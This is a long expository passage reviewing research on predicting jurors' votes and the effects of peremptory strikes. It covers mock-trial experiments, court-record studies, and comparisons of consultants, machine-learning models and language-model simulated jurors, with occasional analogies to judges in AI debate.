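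Traits that predict jurors' votes in one case may fail to predict them in the next, and asking jurors more questions doesn't solve this. Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences*, studied real felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington and Maricopa County, Arizona. They compared jurors who had sat through the same case, which removes differences in the evidence. Jurors who were richer or more religious favoured the prosecution before deliberation, and black jurors favoured the defence, especially when the defendant was also black. In Hepburn's sample, neither race nor church attendance had any clear relationship with the verdict, even though the defendant was black.

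Diamond concluded in 1990 that nobody had found a profile of a good defence or prosecution juror that held across cases. Lieberman (2011), in *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection*, thought the method might have some value but that flawed studies prevented clear conclusions. It makes sense that there is no general profile, since the opinions that matter in a police killing have little to do with those that matter in an insurance dispute. A forecaster therefore more or less has to start again with every case, which is a serious problem for a lawyer who will try the case once but a much smaller one for anybody who repeatedly faces the same sort of question.

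### How much the evidence matters

Some lawyers and social scientists doubt that this is worth much, because they think juries mostly decide on the evidence. Hepburn tested this view by asking people, after they had given their verdicts, to rate how much each piece of evidence helped the side that presented it. When he added these ratings to his statistical model, the model explained 54 percent of the variance in verdicts, and people's attitudes then accounted for less than 2 percent.

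Everyone had read the same six pages, so differences in how strong the evidence seemed came from the participants. The result therefore doesn't show that the evidence itself decided the verdicts. Participants also rated the evidence after giving their verdicts, so some were probably justifying a choice they had already made. Hepburn's interpretation is that attitudes affect the verdict by changing how convincing the evidence looks. He advised consultants to ask about the evidence itself in their community surveys, and he noted that lawyers could use the answers to rework the weak points of their presentation, which would tailor the case to jurors without striking any of them.

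Researchers can measure how much the evidence matters only by comparing cases in which it differs. Hepburn cites a study of former jurors by the psychologist Michael Saks and two colleagues, in which the strength of the evidence had more than seven times as much influence on verdicts as attitudes did, and the amount of evidence more than three times as much. In the trials Lehmann and Smith studied, strengthening the evidence by one standard deviation (a typical difference between one case and another) reduced acquittals about as much as replacing four black jurors on a jury of twelve, or raising every juror's income by about 40 percent.

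So the evidence matters more than the make-up of the jury. But this mostly explains why verdicts differ from one trial to another. Within a given trial the evidence is roughly fixed, and the lawyers want to know how much the choice of jurors could change the result. Changing four of the twelve seats is a lot, but it isn't far-fetched given the number of strikes a side gets in a felony case, although strikes based on race are illegal and the other side is striking jurors too. Prediction should help most when the evidence is close, because when it is overwhelming, nearly all jurors vote the same way whoever they are.

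### Three consultants and two algorithms

Almost none of this research tested consultants themselves. In January 2026, Naik and colleagues published a comparison in which three professional jury consultants and two machine-learning algorithms tried to predict the same people's verdicts.

The researchers recruited 410 mock jurors online for a single case, in which an employee sued for wrongful termination. Each juror filled in a questionnaire about demographics, relevant experience and attitudes to issues such as workplace fairness, discrimination and corporate responsibility. They then read a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments, and chose the plaintiff, the defence or neither.

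Naik and colleagues trained the algorithms on 273 of the jurors and held back the other 137 for the test. One algorithm was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and predicts whatever most of the trees predict. The other, nearest neighbours, finds the training jurors whose answers most resemble the new person's and predicts whatever most of them decided. The three consultants read the same questionnaires and the case materials, without seeing the verdicts or one another's predictions, and labelled each juror as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence. Their score is for the majority view.

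The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 78 of the 137 test jurors had voted for the plaintiff and 59 for the defence, a base rate of about 57 percent for plaintiff votes.

| Forecaster | Correct overall | Plaintiff votes it identified | Defence votes it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "plaintiff" | 78 of 137 (56.9%) | 78 of 78 | 0 of 59 |
| Consultants' majority vote | 95 of 137 (69.3%) | 59 of 78 | 36 of 59 |
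| Nearest neighbours | 109 of 137 (79.6%) | 69 of 78 | 40 of 59 |
| Random forest | 112 of 137 (81.8%) | 67 of 78 | 45 of 59 |

The consultants had some skill. They beat the base rate of 57 percent by 12 percentage points, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 62 to 77 percent, which excludes the base rate. The random forest used the same answers and beat the base rate by 25 points, about twice the consultants' gain. It was right and the consultants wrong about 21 jurors, while the reverse was true of only four. The consultants also agreed with one another fairly closely (0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), so they mostly made the same mistakes, and a fourth consultant probably wouldn't have helped much.

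The consultants' predictions correlated with the verdicts at 0.37, and the random forest's at 0.63. Hepburn's nine opinion questions together correlated with the verdict at 0.38. The two studies used different cases and measured verdicts differently, so the match between the consultants and Hepburn's questions is partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that experienced professionals with a long questionnaire predicted verdicts about as well as two short attitude scales from 1980. It also shows that the older findings, which sound discouraging as small shares of variance, and the 69 percent, which sounds respectable, describe much the same level of skill.

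The consultants and the algorithms worked from the same questionnaires, but the algorithms had also learned from 273 people's verdicts on this case, and the consultants apparently hadn't seen any. Naik and colleagues' claim of "identical informational constraints" therefore seems to be true only of the questionnaires. The consultants had to judge from general experience whether someone who dislikes diversity programmes would side with the employer, while the algorithms could estimate this from the verdicts. Researchers could test human judgement better by letting the consultants study those 273 questionnaires and verdicts first, and test the algorithms better by training them on one employment case and trying them on a different one. Without such tests, nobody can say how much of the 12-point gap comes from the algorithms' skill at combining answers and how much from their extra data.

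This may not matter to a lawyer, since a firm with enough money can collect the extra data. Collecting it takes a few hundred people, a questionnaire and a written summary of the case, which is much less than the live mock trials that some clients already pay for.

The algorithms' accuracy also depended on the number of questions. When Naik and colleagues trained the random forest on random sets of eight attitude questions, about half of those available, its average accuracy fell from 81.8 to 71.4 percent, and that of nearest neighbours fell to 72.3 percent. Both were then barely more accurate than the consultants had been with the whole questionnaire. With about 70 percent of the questions, the two algorithms reached 77 and 78 percent. A judge who cuts a questionnaire in half could therefore remove most of the algorithms' advantage.

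By contrast, adding demographic facts such as race and gender didn't change either algorithm's accuracy. The division between facts and opinions isn't quite clean, because the researchers classed an opinion question, about whether employers should consider race in hiring, as demographic. That question was the random forest's second most important item. But the result agrees with Salerno and colleagues' findings. It also suggests that lawyers lose little accuracy from the ban on strikes based on race or sex if they can ask enough questions about attitudes.

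Other features of the study probably inflate everybody's accuracy. The researchers dropped jurors who chose "neither", who were presumably the hardest to predict. The paper doesn't make clear how many there were, since the training and test groups add up to the full 410. In Hepburn's sample, 13 percent couldn't decide. If the same share had been undecided here, and predictions of how they would vote when pressed had been right half the time, the random forest's accuracy would have been about 78 percent instead of 82.

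The participants also had no reason to hide their opinions. One of the most useful questions asked which side would have a harder time convincing them in a discrimination case. In court, prospective jurors can guess which answer will help them get onto the jury or avoid serving. The participants also judged a written summary, whereas days of testimony at a trial can move a juror a long way from the initial leaning. So no one should expect to reproduce the 82 percent figure in a courtroom. More training data would probably have raised it, though, because the algorithms were still improving as the researchers added jurors.

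### Language models as stand-in jurors

Collecting hundreds of verdicts for each case is slow, and several companies now sell a faster alternative in which a language model plays the jurors. If this worked, anyone with access to a good model could forecast how people would respond to a case without asking them.

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) tested whether AI models from mid-2025 could predict jurors' judgments. When the models generated their own jurors, some were unrealistic. One model produced a 102-year-old who worked part-time as a marine biologist and part-time as a DJ, and another produced Michael Scott, a paper company manager in Scranton, Pennsylvania, who is the main character in the sitcom *The Office*. The researchers therefore recruited about 1,200 real adults eligible for federal jury service. Each read about a robbery in which an accomplice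 had confessed. The confession had one of four wordings, which implicated the defendant more or less directly, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how much it increased the likelihood that they would find him guilty.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked them to predict that person's rating. The predictions were off by an average of 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with 2.03, the average distance between a participant's rating and the group's mean. They treat that number as the natural variation among jurors, but it is also the average error from predicting the group's mean for everyone, and all three models did worse than that.

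The models failed in different ways. Claude rated the confession 2.34 points too low on average, an error that someone with a little real data could partly correct by adding a constant. GPT-4.1's average error was close to zero (−0.04), so its ratings must have been sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The researchers had already noticed in informal trials that the models relied on stereotypes. A simulated Latina nurse would worry about discrimination, and a white veteran would talk about law and order.

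However, the test gave the models very little useful information. Harrington and Stillwell also report how far participants were from the average of their own political group. Combining those figures shows that someone who guessed the true average for each person's group (Democrats, Republicans or independents) would have cut the error only from 2.03 to 2.02. Sex and income would have helped just as little. The models would have done better by ignoring the profiles, and it counts against them that they didn't. But their poor results reflect how little demographics predict at least as much as how well the models can predict, and they don't show how a model would do if it knew a person's opinions.

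In a second phase, Harrington and Stillwell fine-tuned an open-source model, training it further on their mock jurors' answers. They report significant gains in accuracy but call the results preliminary. This fits the wrongful-termination study, where simple algorithms beat the experts after being trained on the judgments of a few hundred people who had considered the same facts. In both studies, local data seems to matter more than the forecaster's intelligence or experience.

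Other tests of language models were also discouraging. Holland & Hart, a law firm, quotes an analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), who used commercially available AI mock jurors to predict the outcomes of two cases. The predictions differed widely from people's decisions and from one another, and the same model could give different answers when asked again. The firm's commentator says this is because people have written almost nothing about how jurors will react to any particular case, so a model has to guess from writing about other cases. That explanation seems right. The commentator also says that a consultant's experience is likely to be a better guide, but the evidence for that is thinner, given how the three consultants did against the algorithms.

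*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used sexual assault cases. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were more consistent than human jurors and slower to convict, but had many of the same psychological biases. Consistency is a fault in a simulated panel, though it may be a virtue in a judge, because the panel is meant to show how real people differ.

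The models named in these studies all came out in 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. The newer models may well do better, particularly if they are given people's opinions. But they still couldn't learn much about a person's vote from five demographic facts if those facts contain almost no information about it.

### From votes to verdicts

The findings so far concern individual votes, but a client cares about the verdict. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated. It reports that the side with a majority on the jurors' first ballot wins more than 90 percent of the time, and describes this as one of the most reliable findings in the field. Someone who could forecast all twelve first votes could therefore usually forecast the verdict.

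Even so, someone who is good at ranking jurors isn't necessarily good at forecasting verdicts. A consultant might rank twelve jurors perfectly from most to least hostile and still get the verdict wrong, because a disastrous witness can push all twelve in the same direction. Someone who can't tell the jurors apart may still forecast the verdict well from the case itself. In about 3,500 trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied, the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury 78 percent of the time. In most of the other trials, the jury was more lenient.

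That leniency limits what we can conclude from an October 2025 demonstration described in UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025). ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated over a case based on a real robbery prosecution and acquitted a teenager whom the real judge had found guilty. A human jury might also have acquitted him, so the models' disagreement with the judge doesn't show whether they can predict juries.

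The best forecasts of verdicts come from surrogate jurors who consider the same case as the jury. Researchers working for one side recruit these surrogates, called a parallel jury, and compare their findings with the real jury's. Across 82 civil trials in 40 states, the parallel jury agreed with the real one about liability 88 percent of the time. Its damages figure was within 25 percent of the real award in 70 percent of the trials.

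The real juries were close to evenly split, so the 88 percent match rate can't be explained by plaintiffs winning nearly all of the trials. The published odds ratio for liability, 53.8, fits only one set of counts, with 72 matches (38 verdicts for one side and 34 for the other) and ten misses. Always guessing the more common verdict would therefore have been right only 51 to 54 percent of the time. The parallel juries beat that by at least 34 percentage points without anyone profiling the real jurors, while the random forest beat its own base rate by 25.

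This makes juries look fairly predictable, at least to people who know the case as well as the jurors do. But a parallel jury can't help a lawyer decide whom to strike. It predicts what a jury will make of the case, and only during the trial, after the real jurors are seated. The lawyers can still change their settlement offer and the rest of their argument at that point.

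## Courtroom and mock-trial experiments on strikes

To tell whether a strike helped, researchers need to know how the struck person would have voted. Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond, who also studied the Mitchell-Stans selection, found a way to learn this in real trials. Ford considers their experiment, reported in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978), the most influential on strikes.

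### Three juries in one courtroom

Zeisel and Diamond added two mock juries to each of twelve criminal trials, with the cooperation of three federal judges in Chicago. One mock jury consisted of people the lawyers had struck. They drew the other at random from people nobody had questioned, and called it the "English jury" because English juries usually sat without any strikes.

They copied a real jury's experience closely, as a note in *The Jury Selection in the Mitchell-Stans Conspiracy Trial* describes. The mock jurors watched the whole trial from the spectators' seats, left the room whenever the real jury did and received the standard fee. The lawyers wrote their strikes on forms, so the people they struck didn't know which side had removed them. At the end, each mock juror recorded a verdict in secret before the group deliberated. The trials lasted between several hours and three weeks,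 on charges from draft evasion to extortion. The main difference from real jury service was that the mock jurors knew their verdict wouldn't count. (The same design would be cheap in AI debate, because researchers can show a recorded debate to any number of extra judges.)

Zeisel and Diamond then estimated what would have happened without strikes, using a method that Bermant and Shapard explain in a detailed critique. The jury without strikes would have been the first twelve people whom the judge had not removed for cause. If the lawyers accepted eight of them and struck four, the votes of those four came from the secret ballot. Zeisel and Diamond never learned how any individual juror on the real jury voted, but in ten of the trials they knew how that jury had split on its first ballot. They assumed that the eight had split in the same proportion, so if the real jury began six to six, they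 counted the eight as four to four.

They converted these first votes into a chance of conviction, using a pattern that Zeisel and Harry Kalven had found in earlier trials. A jury that starts with four guilty votes out of twelve convicts about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for eight guilty votes and about 90 percent for nine. Because the chance rises so steeply in the middle, a few strikes can change it greatly if the panel is divided but have little effect otherwise.

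### Did the strikes change any verdicts?

In seven of the twelve trials, strikes moved the estimated chance of conviction by eight percentage points or less. In the other five, strikes lowered it by 13 to 72 points. Ford singles out two trials, with drops of 30 and 72 points. In the trial with the 72-point drop, the jury without strikes would have started with eight votes for guilty and four for not guilty. The real jury started with four votes for guilty and eight for not guilty, and it acquitted.

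The acquittals in both trials may have had little to do with strikes removing people who would have convicted. The judges called both acquittals "without merit", but judges made that comment in only three of the twelve trials, which is close to how often judges and juries disagree anyway.

The 72-point figure is also shaky. Only six of the first twelve people in that trial ended up on the jury, and two of the six the lawyers struck refused to take part in the experiment. The reported total of eight guilty votes therefore seems to consist of two votes assigned to the six seated jurors, four cast by the struck people who took part, and two assigned to the pair who refused. But the six seated jurors could have cast anywhere from none to all four of the real jury's guilty votes, and the absent pair could have voted either way. The jury without strikes might have started with as few as four guilty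 votes, in which case the strikes changed nothing, or as many as ten, in which case they changed more than Zeisel and Diamond estimated.

In two other trials, the lawyers would not let Zeisel and Diamond learn the first-ballot vote. The researchers assumed five guilty votes because the juries had deliberated for a long time before acquitting. The real juries may also have discussed the case before their first ballot, whereas the mock jurors voted before any discussion. Bermant and Shapard admire the experiment but are not persuaded by its evidence that strikes changed verdicts. They point out that even random strikes would sometimes produce large swings.

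One result doesn't depend on this reconstruction. People on the English juries, who hadn't been questioned, were significantly more likely to vote guilty than either the real jurors or the people the lawyers had struck, and those two groups voted much alike. Part of the reason is probably that judges had already removed some biased people for cause from the group they questioned. Zeisel and Diamond also suggest that answering questions about bias and fairness made people demand stronger proof. If they are right, voir dire can change how jurors reach a decision, in addition to changing who serves. The strikes may still have been useful even though seated and struck jurors voted alike, because the struck group mixed people the prosecution had rejected with people the defence had rejected.

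### Scoring the lawyers

Zeisel and Diamond also gave each lawyer a score from −100 to +100, which compares the effect of the lawyer's strikes with the best and worst possible. For example, suppose a prosecutor has six strikes and a panel of 28 people, 22 of whom would vote guilty. Removing all six people who would vote not guilty raises the guilty share from 79 to 100 percent and earns +100. Removing six people who would vote guilty lowers the share to 73 percent and earns −100. Removing only four people, two of each kind, raises the share to 83 percent, which is about a fifth of the possible gain and earns about +20.

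| | Prosecutors | Defence lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.5 | +17.0 |
| Lowest and highest scores | −61 and +62 | −62 and +48 |
| Average distance from the mean | 38 | 25 |
| Strikes used in the twelve trials | 31 | 54 |
| Expected score for random strikes on the panel described above | −21 | +9 |

Zeisel and Diamond thought the lawyers' collective performance was "not impressive", and Ford concludes that the prosecutors had essentially no effect. But zero is a misleading baseline for the scores. Random strikes leave the share of guilty votes unchanged on average, but their average score isn't zero. On a panel with 22 guilty votes out of 28, a prosecutor can lower the guilty share by only six points but can raise it by 21. The scoring formula divides any loss by six and any gain by 21, so a loss lowers the score much more than an equal gain raises it.

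Bermant and Shapard calculated that a prosecutor striking at random on that panel would average −21, and a defence lawyer making ten random strikes would average +9. By comparison, the prosecutors seem to have had some skill after all, and the defence lawyers less skill than their +17.0 suggests. Nobody can say exactly how much skill either side had, because the right comparison depends on how each panel leaned, and the panels differed.

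Twelve trials are also too few to establish whether lawyers have modest skill or none. Ford tested the defence lawyers' average against zero and got a p-value of about 0.10, meaning an average at least this far from zero would occur about one time in ten if the true average were zero. The same figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to +38, which includes both no effect and a substantial one. The prosecutors' scores varied more, so their interval is wider, extending roughly 30 points on either side of zero. Zeisel and Diamond would have needed about 30 trials to have a good chance of detecting a true average of +17.

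An average near zero can hide large effects on particular trials. A prosecutor who scores +62 in one trial and −61 in the next averages close to zero but has changed both juries, and each defendant is tried only once. The opposing lawyer's performance matters too. The chance of conviction fell most when the defence lawyer far outscored the prosecutor, though this is partly inevitable because Zeisel and Diamond calculated the lawyers' scores and the chance of conviction from the same votes.

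Strikes can change a verdict even when the lawyers have no skill, so these swings don't show that some of the lawyers were very good and others very bad. On the panel of 28, a prosecutor who struck six people at random would get the worst possible score about one time in five. This is a good reason to worry about whether similar defendants get similar verdicts, but striking at random doesn't help a lawyer win more often. Similarly, an AI debater that can remove judges but can't predict their votes could change the outcome of a debate, but it wouldn't win more often.

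In ten of the experiment's trials the defence had ten strikes and the prosecution six, and in the other two each side had three. The lawyers used only 85 of these 172 strikes, so a shortage of strikes was probably not the main thing holding them back. A shortage of information is more likely, because the judges did all the questioning themselves. The lawyers might have done better if they had been able to ask their own questions.

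### When both sides strike the same person

*Clear Choices and Guesswork in Peremptory Challenges in Federal Criminal Trials* (Finkelstein and Levin, 1997) measures guesswork in strikes without using mock jurors. It examines sixteen trials in New York in which the prosecution and the defence submitted their strikes at the same time, so neither knew whom the other had chosen. The two sides quite often struck the same person.

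This is odd, because a prospective juror who is likely to convict is bad for the defence and good for the prosecution. If both lawyers could tell which way people leaned, they would almost never choose to strike the same person.

The overlap between the two sides' strikes indicates how many of the strikes are guesses. Suppose again that the panel has 28 people, and that the prosecution strikes six and the defence ten. If both sides choose at random, they will on average pick about two of the same people (6 × 10 / 28 = 2.1). Now suppose that half of each side's strikes are obvious. The prosecution removes three people who plainly favour the defence, the defence removes five who plainly favour the prosecution, and both sides guess among the other 20. Their guesses will then overlap on less than one person on average (3 × 5 / 20 = 0.75).

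Finkelstein and Levin built a mathematical model on this principle. It divided prospective jurors into clear choices, whom any lawyer on the same side would strike, and guesses, about whom lawyers would disagree. They concluded that only a small proportion of the strikes were clear choices.

However, the method measures only whether lawyers would agree. If every prosecutor believed the same false stereotype, the model would count the resulting strikes as clear choices. Opposing lawyers can also both have good reasons to strike the same person. Someone domineering and hard to read is a risk to both sides, and a cautious lawyer may prefer to remove that risk. Such overlaps make the model overestimate the amount of guessing, though they probably don't explain most of it.

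The three consultants in the 2026 wrongful-termination study agreed with one another fairly closely after reading the same long questionnaire. This suggests that professionals who assess jurors reach similar conclusions when they have enough information, so the New York lawyers may have disagreed mainly because they had too little. The comparison is loose, since the consultants were labelling online participants and not making strikes.

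### Rules of thumb against statistics

Lawyers who know little about prospective jurors fall back on stereotypes. Olczak, Kaplan and Penrod reported three studies of this in *Attorneys' Lay Psychology and Its Effectiveness in Selecting Jurors* (1991). According to Ford, most of the lawyers relied on only two or three characteristics when deciding whom to strike. Cleary notes that trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates in these studies.

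The stereotypes also vary from place to place. Ford cites a study from Queensland in which defence lawyers struck younger, casually dressed people, which is the opposite of the usual advice in the United States. Such people may favour the defence in one country and the prosecution in the other, but Ford suggests a more worrying possibility, that lawyers in each country have picked up different folklore.

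Some of the folklore is correct. In the trials that Lehmann and Smith studied, prosecutors preferred richer jurors and defence lawyers preferred poorer ones, and income affected verdicts as both sides expected. But the lawyers were wrong about the effects of some other characteristics.

Lawyers learn so little about jurors from a career in court because they get very little feedback. The 19 Boston-area lawyers in *Practicing Attorneys' Jury Selection Strategies* (Penrod, 1980) had tried an average of 96 jury cases each, but each trial normally gives a lawyer one verdict from the whole jury, with no record of who leaned which way at the start. The algorithms in the wrongful-termination study, by contrast, learned from 273 individual verdicts on the same case. An AI debater might train on many thousands of judged debates and see how each judge voted, so the lawyers' failure to improve with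 experience is weak evidence about whether the AI would improve.

*Juror Selection* (Horowitz, 1980) tested whether replacing stereotypes with statistics helps lawyers choose jurors. Horowitz had 48 law students play defence lawyers. He trained some in lawyers' conventional methods and others in systematic social-science methods, which rely on measured relationships between people's characteristics and their verdicts. He randomly assigned each student to one of four criminal cases. The students read a summary of the evidence, questioned prospective jurors and tried to choose those most likely to acquit. The prospective jurors had already filled in a sheet with basic facts such as age, occupation and marital status. The 69 mock jurors, who were taking evening courses at the University of Toledo, then listened to recordings of the cases and gave individual verdicts.

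Neither the systematic method nor intuition was better overall. The systematic method did better than intuition in cases where the characteristics it relied on were strongly related to the verdict, and worse where they were weakly related or unrelated. Students given a formula that predicted verdicts poorly may have followed it anyway and paid less attention to what people said during questioning.

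The 48 students were divided among two methods and four cases, leaving only about six per combination, so the exact pattern may not be reliable. The students were also beginners, and no opposing lawyer was striking the jurors they liked. But the general conclusion fits the prediction studies, in which a characteristic that was predictive in one case often wasn't in the next.

A lawyer has to choose which method to trust before the trial, and Diamond wrote in 1990 that nobody had found a way to identify the cases in which scientific jury selection would work. A well-funded lawyer can now get some idea of whether a formula will work by testing it on mock jurors, as in the wrongful-termination study, and can go back to listening if the formula does no better than the base rate. An AI debater could run the same test on records of its judges' past decisions, so Horowitz's result is a weaker objection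 to statistical selection than it looks.

### Strikes in real felony trials

Most of this evidence is discouraging for lawyers, but two studies of real felony cases are less so. For *Felony Voir Dire*, Johnson and Haney (1994) observed jury selection in four trials in Santa Cruz County, California. They surveyed prospective jurors and later interviewed 29 who had been excused and 15 who had served. They found that jury selection effectively removed people with a general bias against either side, and that it seemed to make the juries more homogeneous.

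This is broadly compatible with the Chicago results. If each side removes the people most hostile to it, the jury's average leaning may hardly change, even though the extremes are gone. Consultants also mean removing hostile people when they call their work "deselection". But Johnson and Haney interviewed only 44 people from four trials, and they measured general attitudes, which predict votes only in some cases. They also didn't have struck jurors sit through the trials and vote, so their study can't show whether those jurors would have decided differently.

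They also found that about a quarter of the talk during voir dire covered demographic and biographical facts that a questionnaire could have collected. These facts predict verdicts least well, so courts could give lawyers a good deal more useful information without spending more time on questioning.

*Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025), a much larger study, examined non-capital criminal jury trials in a large Florida county between January 2015 and September 2017. It compared defendants whose lawyers had used every strike with defendants whose lawyers had stopped one short. A lawyer who stopped one short chose not to remove another person, whereas a lawyer who ran out may have wanted to remove more. If the cases are otherwise alike, any difference in conviction rates should come from who happened to be on the panel.

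Defendants whose lawyers ran out of strikes were convicted significantly more often. Black defendants accounted for this result, with a conviction rate about 19 percentage points higher when their lawyers had used every strike. The finding held in most versions of the analysis, including those that controlled for the strength of the evidence, the lawyers' experience, the judge and the make-up of the panel.

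This is the best evidence so far that lawyers can detect real differences between jurors. If their strikes were pure guesses, running out of strikes would be unrelated to who was on the panel, and the conviction rates should have been the same. The main doubt is that the cases may not have been otherwise alike. A lawyer who expects to lose might strike more freely, and the researchers could adjust only for what the records contained. Even if the panels explain the whole effect, it shows only that lawyers can tell a bad panel from a better one, which is easier than picking out the right individuals.

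The Florida results also suggest that the limit on strikes matters more than it did in Chicago. In 55 percent of the trials, the defence used all its strikes or all but one. Kostyshak and Sukhatme think giving both sides more strikes could help defendants, especially black defendants, by making verdicts depend less on which panel they happen to draw.

### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies randomly assigned consultants to real trials. Apart from the Florida study, they are also small, and the courtroom data are about thirty years old or more. The lawyers in Chicago couldn't search for a prospective juror's social media posts or buy a survey of several hundred online mock jurors, so their scores may be weak evidence of what a rich client's lawyers can do now.

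A randomised test of scientific jury selection would probably have attracted attention if anyone had run one. In 2011 Lieberman was still calling for high-quality evaluations of the practice, and in 2025 Kostyshak and Sukhatme described their work as the first causal evidence on how strikes affect conviction rates. However, they tested the effect of chance differences between jury panels, not the value of expert advice.

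Researchers could test consultants fairly by assigning them to trials at random, because with enough trials, the groups with and without consultants would be similar on average. Cleary doubts that a fair comparison is feasible, arguing that conditions would have to be identical in both groups, but similarity on average is enough. The main obstacles are the number of trials required and clients' reluctance to let chance decide whether they get help.

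Researchers could avoid both obstacles by adapting Zeisel and Diamond's design. They could ask a consultant to write down in advance whom to strike, but let the lawyers strike whomever they liked, so that no client would have to give up anything. They could then pay the people whom either the consultant or the lawyers had rejected to watch the trial and vote. Even a few dozen trials would provide hundreds of individual votes for comparing the consultant's choices with the lawyers'.

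## Records of real trials and arbitrations

Courts assign people to jury panels more or less at random, so some defendants face a friendlier panel than others by chance. Researchers can use this variation to test whether a jury's makeup affects its verdict. If it didn't, lawyers could gain nothing by choosing jurors, however well they predicted votes. Researchers can also use court records to measure how much lawyers' strikes change the juries that chance would have produced.

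### Does it matter who sits?

Economists compare jury panels as they stood before anyone used a strike, because comparing the verdicts of seated juries can mislead. Hoekstra and Street point out that prosecutors, defence lawyers and the jurors themselves all influence who is seated. If juries with many women convicted less often, women might be more lenient, or good defence lawyers might both prefer women and win more cases.

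This works only if courts form panels at random. Kostyshak and Sukhatme tested whether the make-up of panels in the Florida county they studied was related to facts about the defendants, lawyers and charges. Nine of their 96 comparisons were statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance, and all the relationships were very small. The panels were therefore close enough to random for most purposes.

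In the best-known study of this kind, from 2012, the economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson examined trials in two largely white Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake. According to Kostyshak and Sukhatme's summary, juries drawn from all-white panels were 16 percentage points more likely to convict black defendants than white ones. When the panel included at least one black person, the gap disappeared, even if that person didn't end up on the jury.

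A black person in the jury pool who never served may still have affected the verdict by using up one of the prosecutor's strikes. A prosecutor who expects black jurors to favour a black defendant will strike that person, and then has one fewer strike to use on others who might favour the defendant. If so, individual strikes help prosecutors. But one strike is unlikely to account for all 16 points, and the other people on the panel may also have thought or spoken differently in a racially mixed group.

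*The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2014) applied the same approach to jurors' age in more than 700 Florida felony trials. Defendants who happened to get an older panel were much more likely to be convicted. Prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defence lawyers older ones, so both sides were right about the direction of the effect.

In *Race, Gender, and Juries*, Flanagan (2018) studied race and sex together in about 737 felony trials in North Carolina. Panels with more white men were more likely to convict black men relative to white men. Panels with more black men were more likely to acquit all defendants, especially black men.

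He also found that each prosecution strike was associated with an increase of 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points in the conviction rate of black defendants. If every strike had the same effect, the six strikes that a North Carolina prosecutor gets in an ordinary felony case would add 14 to 17 percentage points. But prosecutors don't use strikes at random. Those who use more may also prepare more thoroughly, which would inflate the estimate. Prosecutors probably also strike more people when a panel is hostile, which would lower it.

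Even a reliable pattern like this can reverse in a different kind of case. In an interview broadcast by KANW, a public radio station, Flanagan discussed the Georgia trial of three white men for killing Ahmaud Arbery, a black man. He thought both sides probably expected black jurors to be more likely to convict, although they are usually more likely to acquit. The jury had eleven white members and one black member, in a county where nearly 27 percent of residents are black, but it still convicted all three men of murder.

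In *The Effect of Own-Gender Juries on Conviction Rates*, Hoekstra and Street studied whether jurors favour defendants of their own sex. They used a second source of chance, the random order of the people on a panel. In most Florida trials, the first six people whom nobody removes become the jury, so the fifth person in line is much more likely to serve than the fortieth. Hoekstra and Street weighted each person by the estimated probability that someone in that position would be seated, to calculate how many jurors of their own sex each defendant could expect before the lawyers did anything.

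A study of two large counties found that raising the expected share of jurors of the defendant's sex by about ten percentage points reduced convictions on drug charges by 18 percentage points. It found no evidence of an effect for other charges. Ten percent of a six-person jury is 0.6 of a juror, and it is hard to believe that so small a change would alter 18 verdicts in every hundred. If jurors sympathise with defendants of their own sex, one would also expect an effect in burglary and assault trials. The true effect is probably a good deal smaller.

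The same doubt applies less strongly to all these studies. With several hundred trials, a researcher can detect only large effects, so statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. But even if the true effects were half as big, the panel a defendant happened to draw would still matter a lot.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme's results also suggest that studies of race, age and sex miss much of the difference between jurors. Across all defendants, those whose lawyers ran out of strikes were convicted about 12 percentage points more often than those whose lawyers stopped one short. The estimate for defendants who weren't black was only 4 to 7 points and could have been due to chance. The effect of running out of strikes stayed about the same size when the researchers adjusted for the panel's race, sex, age, income and party registration, although some of these seemed to matter. For black defendants,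 for example, a typical increase in the share of registered Republicans went with a conviction rate about 11 points higher, though the evidence for this was weak.

So the defence lawyers who kept striking prospective jurors seem to have been reacting to something else about them, perhaps what they said or how they behaved during voir dire. This fits the mock-juror studies, in which people's opinions predicted their votes better than their backgrounds did.

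### Do strikes change who sits?

For six years Francis Dolan, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, kept a digital record of the prospective jurors questioned in his courtroom, mainly to help him manage a heavy caseload. After he retired, he analysed 277 of his civil trials with Shari Diamond and two other researchers. Most of the trials were about minor car accidents. Each side usually had five strikes, and a quarter of the prospective jurors were black.

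*Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (American Bar Foundation, 2010) reports that the two sides showed opposite patterns in the potential jurors they removed. The defence removed 25 percent of the available black men and 22 percent of the black women, compared with 13 percent of other men and 15 percent of other women. It also tended to remove poorer people. The plaintiffs' lawyers removed fewer black people and more of the wealthier people. Both patterns were clear enough to suggest that lawyers were using race, which the law forbids. But they offset each other so closely that the overall mix of people was essentially the same after these removals as before.

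Diamond and her colleagues found that the number of juries with at least two black members was close to what a random draw would produce. They concluded that the size of a jury affects how many black people serve on it much more than strikes do. The table also covers juries with no black members, and its random-draw figures for them are calculated from the same assumption that a quarter of the panel is black.

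| Juries | Random draw | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Six-person, two or more black members | 46% | 42% |
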